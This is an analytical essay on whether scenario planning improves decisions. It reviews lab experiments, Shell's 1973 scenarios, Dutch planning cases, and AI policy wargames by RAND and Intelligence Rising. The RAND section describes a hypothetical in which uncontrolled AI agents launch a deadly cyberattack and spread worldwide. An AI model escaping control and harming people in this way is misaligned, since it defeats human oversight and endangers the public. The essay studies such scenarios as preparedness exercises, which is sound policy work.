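Scenario exercises also take money and time. More than 70 experts took part in the first British set, and officials who spend a week in workshops can't spend it drafting a law. To judge whether the time is well spent, it helps to separate changed opinions, changed plans and better outcomes. Suppose the team designing the AI licensing office takes part in an exercise. Its members may change their opinion and decide that rapid progress is more likely than they had assumed. If they then sign an agreement to borrow inspectors, they have changed their plan. The outcome is better only if those inspectors later prevent harm that the office would otherwise have missed.

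Scenario planning can fail to improve decisions at any stage. People often change their minds but leave the budget as it was. A new plan can also be worse than the old one, for example if a single vivid scenario frightens ministers into spending everything on one danger.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments can show whether scenario planning itself changed anything, because researchers compare participants with similar people who did not take part. Very few researchers have run such experiments. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) discusses the best-known ones.

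The problem scenario planners are trying to solve seems to be real. In a study from 2000, Audia and colleagues gave two groups the same task, responding to a radical change in an organisation's surroundings. One group saw good figures for the organisation's past performance, and the other saw poor ones. People who saw the good figures were less likely to recognise the need for a new strategy.

The most cited experiment on scenario planning itself is Schoemaker's, from 1993. He studied MBA students' confidence ranges, the low and high values between which they were fairly sure an answer would fall. One question was about the number of medals won at a forthcoming Olympics. He argued that scenarios correct overly narrow ranges through another error of judgment, the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely. In his account, a student who has written a convincing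 story about an extreme result finds that result more likely and widens the range to include it.

Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. If people say they are 90% sure of their ranges but the true answer falls inside only half the time, wider ranges would be better. If the answer already falls inside 90% of the time, widening the ranges would only make them less informative.

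Schoemaker did not assign students to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Later experiments also cast doubt on his explanation, the conjunction fallacy. In 2015, Phadnis and colleagues published three experiments on how scenarios affect experts' judgments of long-range investments. Their scenario process was different but also used written narratives, so the fallacy should have appeared if it was the cause. It did not, and Derbyshire and colleagues did not find it in their own experiment either. These results do not settle whether scenarios help in some other way. The fallacy may still operate in some exercises, since Tetlock's experts did give inflated probabilities to futures they had imagined in detail.

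Meissner and Wulf (2013) used a stronger design. They randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group, and reported cognitive benefits. They studied framing bias, which makes people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An official with this bias might approve a test that "catches 90% of dangerous systems" but reject the same test if it "misses 10%". Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute differences between the groups to the exercise, and the partial process helps show how much of the exercise people need.

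Meissner and Wulf also claimed that their results would apply more widely because they had assigned people at random. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that this confuses random assignment with random sampling. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but the participants would be representative of executives or ministers only if they were sampled at random from the people who normally do scenario planning. For the results to apply more widely, the task would also have to resemble a real one, with many connected factors and colleagues who argue back.

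Some evidence suggests that scenario exercises can introduce bias as well as reduce it. For *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) ran experiments with volunteers in several countries, using high-threat and low-threat descriptions of organisations such as a zoo and a confectionery company. Even very small changes in the information biased several parts of people's thinking. Crawford lists a lack of control conditions among her limitations, so the results don't show whether people would have been more or less biased without scenarios. They do suggest that whoever writes the licensing team's briefing has a good deal of influence over the resulting scenarios.

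### Why the experiments are so few

Derbyshire and colleagues note that researchers have tested few of the many techniques for creating scenarios. One reason is a belief that experiments do not suit the subject. In 1977, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg objected that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how real organisations behave. A scenario exercise also has many steps, and its effect may depend on how those steps work together in a particular group.

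Derbyshire and colleagues answer with a comparison from medicine. Some diseases have both social and biological causes, and a patient may need two treatments that work better together than alone. Doctors still test each treatment separately, then test the combination. Researchers could similarly test one step of a scenario exercise, such as writing narratives, and then the whole process. They would still need case studies to learn how any change came about.

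The practical obstacles to testing scenario planning are harder to overcome. If half of a company's executives do the exercise, they will talk about it with the other half, who can then no longer serve as a control group. Recruiting participants online solves that problem, but they are then usually strangers who work alone. As Crawford notes in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, quoting Chermack, practitioners also tailor each exercise to its client, so two studies of "scenario planning" may have tested quite different things.

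For this reason, Derbyshire and colleagues prefer conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different method or group, to exact repetitions, and they don't expect the same result each time. This is sensible up to a point, but it lets defenders of scenario planning blame any disappointing result on the setting. Derbyshire and colleagues do accept that a real effect should appear more often than not. That would be a much better test if researchers said in advance how many failures would count against scenario planning.

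No experiment on scenario planning appears to have combined random sampling with random assignment. Existing studies mostly examine opinions and judgments made during an exercise. None followed a government's plan through an abrupt change in technology.

### How much credit Shell's scenarios deserve

People usually cite Shell's experience, rather than experiments, as evidence that scenario planning works. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) repeats the common claim that scenario planning helped Shell get through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. This claim is about outcomes, so the fact that Shell's scenarios included an oil shock is not enough to support it.

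Wack's team foresaw a price shock, though not its date. It is less clear how much this changed managers' opinions. When Wack retired, he said managers' mental maps were among the hardest things to change.

There is better evidence that scenarios became part of how Shell made plans. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019) reports that by the 1990s Shell had a policy of testing every significant investment proposal against different scenarios before deciding on it. Such a policy forces managers to consider several futures even if they privately believe in one, but it is not evidence that they made better investments.

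To credit the scenarios with Shell's results, a historian would need to know which projects the company cancelled or changed because of them, what it would have done otherwise, and how similar companies fared without scenarios. Wack's own account is weak evidence on these points. Shell's decentralised structure might also have helped it respond quickly even without the scenarios.

Shell's example is also hard to judge because people tend to remember the companies whose scenarios came true. Suppose 20 companies wrote scenarios in the early 1970s, and each had an independent 5% chance of describing the next big shock by luck. The chance that at least one of them got it right would be 64%. Shell's team made a serious argument about the oil exporters' motives, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. But a fair test would include the companies whose scenarios missed the shock.

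The Shell case also involved an embargo, so planners can learn something from it about preparing for an abrupt change in supply and politics, but little about whether scenarios help when a technology starts improving faster or slower.

### Widely used, but not always as intended

A Dutch survey published in 2008 covered people working in government departments and related research institutes. Nearly all of them knew about scenarios, and more than 90% used them. Fewer than 30% used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing what the others said. The survey doesn't show whether scenarios improved decisions, because an official can "use" a scenario study by copying one figure from it.

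Dammers and colleagues describe several similar cases in their guide for PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. In 2006, Dutch planners published long-term scenarios for the economy and the environment. The housing ministry used the full range for only a few policies. It based some of its most important decisions, including agreements on where to build new homes, on a single scenario or forecast.

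A set of scenarios can include the future that occurs and still fail to prepare people for it. Randstad 2040, a strategy for the urban west of the Netherlands, considered only the two scenarios with high economic growth. Officials deliberately left out the low-growth scenarios because they saw high growth as a goal and feared that considering anything else would undermine optimism. When the financial crisis arrived in 2008, nobody could tell which planned investments would still be worthwhile if growth was low.

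Studies of motorway extensions had a similar problem. Most of them presented only one scenario, usually the one with the highest growth in traffic, and described it as a middle estimate. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an extension costs €400 million:

| Growth in traffic | Benefits | Benefits minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| High | €600 million | +€200 million |
| Low | €300 million | −€100 million |

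A minister who sees only the first row will build the road, while one who sees both rows might buy the land now and wait a few years before building.

Policymakers gave understandable reasons for narrowing the range of scenarios. They found it hard to develop a policy for several futures at once, and the scenario studies often gave no practical advice on how to do it. Negotiations between many organisations also seemed to require one simple picture of the future. Some researchers were under pressure to choose scenarios that favoured a particular project, which is harder to excuse. Using one scenario can also be a deliberate precaution. For example, Dutch law requires ministries to assess air quality near roads using the scenario with the most traffic, which protects the environment but risks overspending.

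Shell could impose its testing rule from the top. Governments find this harder because many independent organisations contribute to a policy, and nobody can tell all of them how to use a scenario.

In Britain, GO-Science reports that departments across government used its 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policies and that the set is in regular demand. This is good evidence that officials find the scenarios useful, but demand alone doesn't show that any policy improved. GO-Science had warned that experts developed the 2023 set quickly for a summit on AI safety, and that it might not suit every policy question without changes. But changes can also cause problems, as when the health department's version of the 2026 set took high AI capability as given, much as the Dutch strategy assumed high growth.

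### RAND's exercises on advanced AI

Officials can act out scenarios instead of reading them. RAND has done this for advanced AI, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations. In RAND's "Infinite Potential" series, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and usually has 10 to 16 players.

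Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the procedure in detail. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who discuss their aims and options. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world. They advise the president again and reconsider their first recommendations.

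RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants' advice depended mainly on who or what they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict. If it was an AI system that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China to stop the system from spreading. They could not easily do both, so they asked for a faster way to trace an attack to its source. They also identified steps that would help regardless of who or what was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of essential services.

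Two other exercises in the series used the same format:

| Exercise | Runs | The crisis | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has already done so | Advice depended on whether players worried more about losing to China or about the dangers of AI itself |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and several groups try to obtain similar weapons | The most urgent need was better monitoring for disease outbreaks |

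The Two Moonshots result suggests that an exercise can expose a disagreement without settling it (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Players who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who feared the technology more were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. An official who reads only the final recommendation might learn more about which players took part than about the crisis.

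The finding about disease monitoring may be more useful because it depends less on such beliefs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew it from sessions with 119 participants. A government would also want early warning of a natural pandemic, so it could justify spending on monitoring even if it thought AI-designed viruses were unlikely.

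RAND did not design these exercises to measure whether players make better decisions afterwards. Girven, who works on the series, describes its aim as preparedness and the sessions as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than they can follow. The sessions do seem to be evidence of what people say under pressure in a meeting. But the notetakers were specifically looking for missing capabilities and plans, so it isn't surprising that every report lists some. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the groups harder to compare.

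Players who change their advice in the second turn do so partly because the facilitator has just told them who was responsible, which a real government might not find out for months. To measure learning, RAND could randomly assign some groups to play and others to read a briefing, then give them all a different crisis a month later. If the groups that had played asked better questions or found the right authority faster, that would be some evidence that the exercise had helped.

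### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game about competition in AI is Intelligence Rising, which began as a role-play exercise in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the game's creators Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox wrote that role-play had a good record in forecasting, strategy and education in fields such as business and medicine, and argued that it could reveal plausible futures and important decision points for AI.

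Four teams play two states and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams don't learn each other's choices until all have committed, and some actions stay secret even then. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often using dice.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox were also the facilitators of the 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024, that their 2024 paper covers. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Several patterns kept coming back:

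- Companies developed AI faster than governments could regulate it, and governments mostly reacted to the last problem.
- When governments acted firmly on safety early in the game, their attention sometimes moved elsewhere in later turns.
- States that negotiated at the last minute usually failed to reach a satisfactory agreement, and some broke the agreements they had made.
- No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

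The last result is striking because many players knew about the risks and had talked about them during the game. But it shouldn't be read as a forecast, because the teams were trying to win and no one would lose their job or die if a fictional release went wrong.

The result about slow governments is partly built into the rules, because the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players often failed to act early enough, but this doesn't show that real companies would outpace real governments by the same margin.

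The facilitators acknowledge other weaknesses. They designed, ran and wrote about the game themselves, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Western countries and found it easier to play Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. The facilitators think players leave with more respect for how uncertain the future of AI is, but this is their impression, not a measured effect. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre that helped develop the game, explains that players also complete surveys before and after playing. Those surveys could show changes of opinion much better than a facilitator's memory.

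In 2019, the designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. By 2024, they thought the faster version had been more accurate than their own estimates. They also say that playing through rapid progress so often helped them adjust their work after ChatGPT appeared, although its release still surprised them. This is the paper's clearest claim that the game changed anyone's plans, but it comes from three people who had run the game for years, and a minister who plays for one afternoon may not benefit in the same way.

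Other organisers have reported changed opinions after a single event. In Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), participants considered a future in which AI could do effectively every job by 2030. They arrived with ideas about retraining and unemployment insurance, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. The organisers thought this change might be the most important result of the exercise. It could also be a step backwards for a labour ministry, because the ministry would still have to pay benefits while it considered the question.

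### How to test for better outcomes

Most of the evidence so far on scenario planning for abrupt changes in technology is of changed opinions, which organisers or participants usually report themselves. A few accounts describe changed plans. There is no good evidence yet that scenario planning has led to better outcomes when a technology changed abruptly, partly because few people have looked for it and partly because such changes are so rare that any effect is hard to detect.

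Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 100 public agencies to do a scenario exercise. Over the next five years, five agencies in each group face an abrupt change. Four of the five that did the exercise respond well, compared with two of the five that did not. Even if the exercise had no effect, an apparent benefit at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

A sudden advance in AI might affect all 100 agencies in the same month, which would give researchers far more responses to compare. But the researchers would still be learning about only one event, and agencies that had prepared well for it might handle the next one badly.

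Derbyshire and colleagues suggest a more manageable test, in which researchers study a scenario exercise in a real company and then repeat the study in several others. They think a research council would be willing to fund it. The same design would work for government departments, and researchers could measure the quality of plans without waiting for a disaster. Each department would write down its plan, spend the same number of hours on either a scenario exercise or other planning work, and then revise the plan. Outside assessors who did not know which departments had done the exercise would test every plan against surprises that were not in the scenarios.

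Even the licensing office could collect some evidence with little effort. Before the next exercise, each official could write down what the law should contain, how many inspectors to hire and what would change their mind. They could answer the same questions a week after the exercise and again after six months, and check whether anybody had altered the draft law or the budget. Results from one office with no control group would prove little. But if the answers changed after a week and the law and the budget were still the same after six months, the officials would know that the exercise had changed only opinions.
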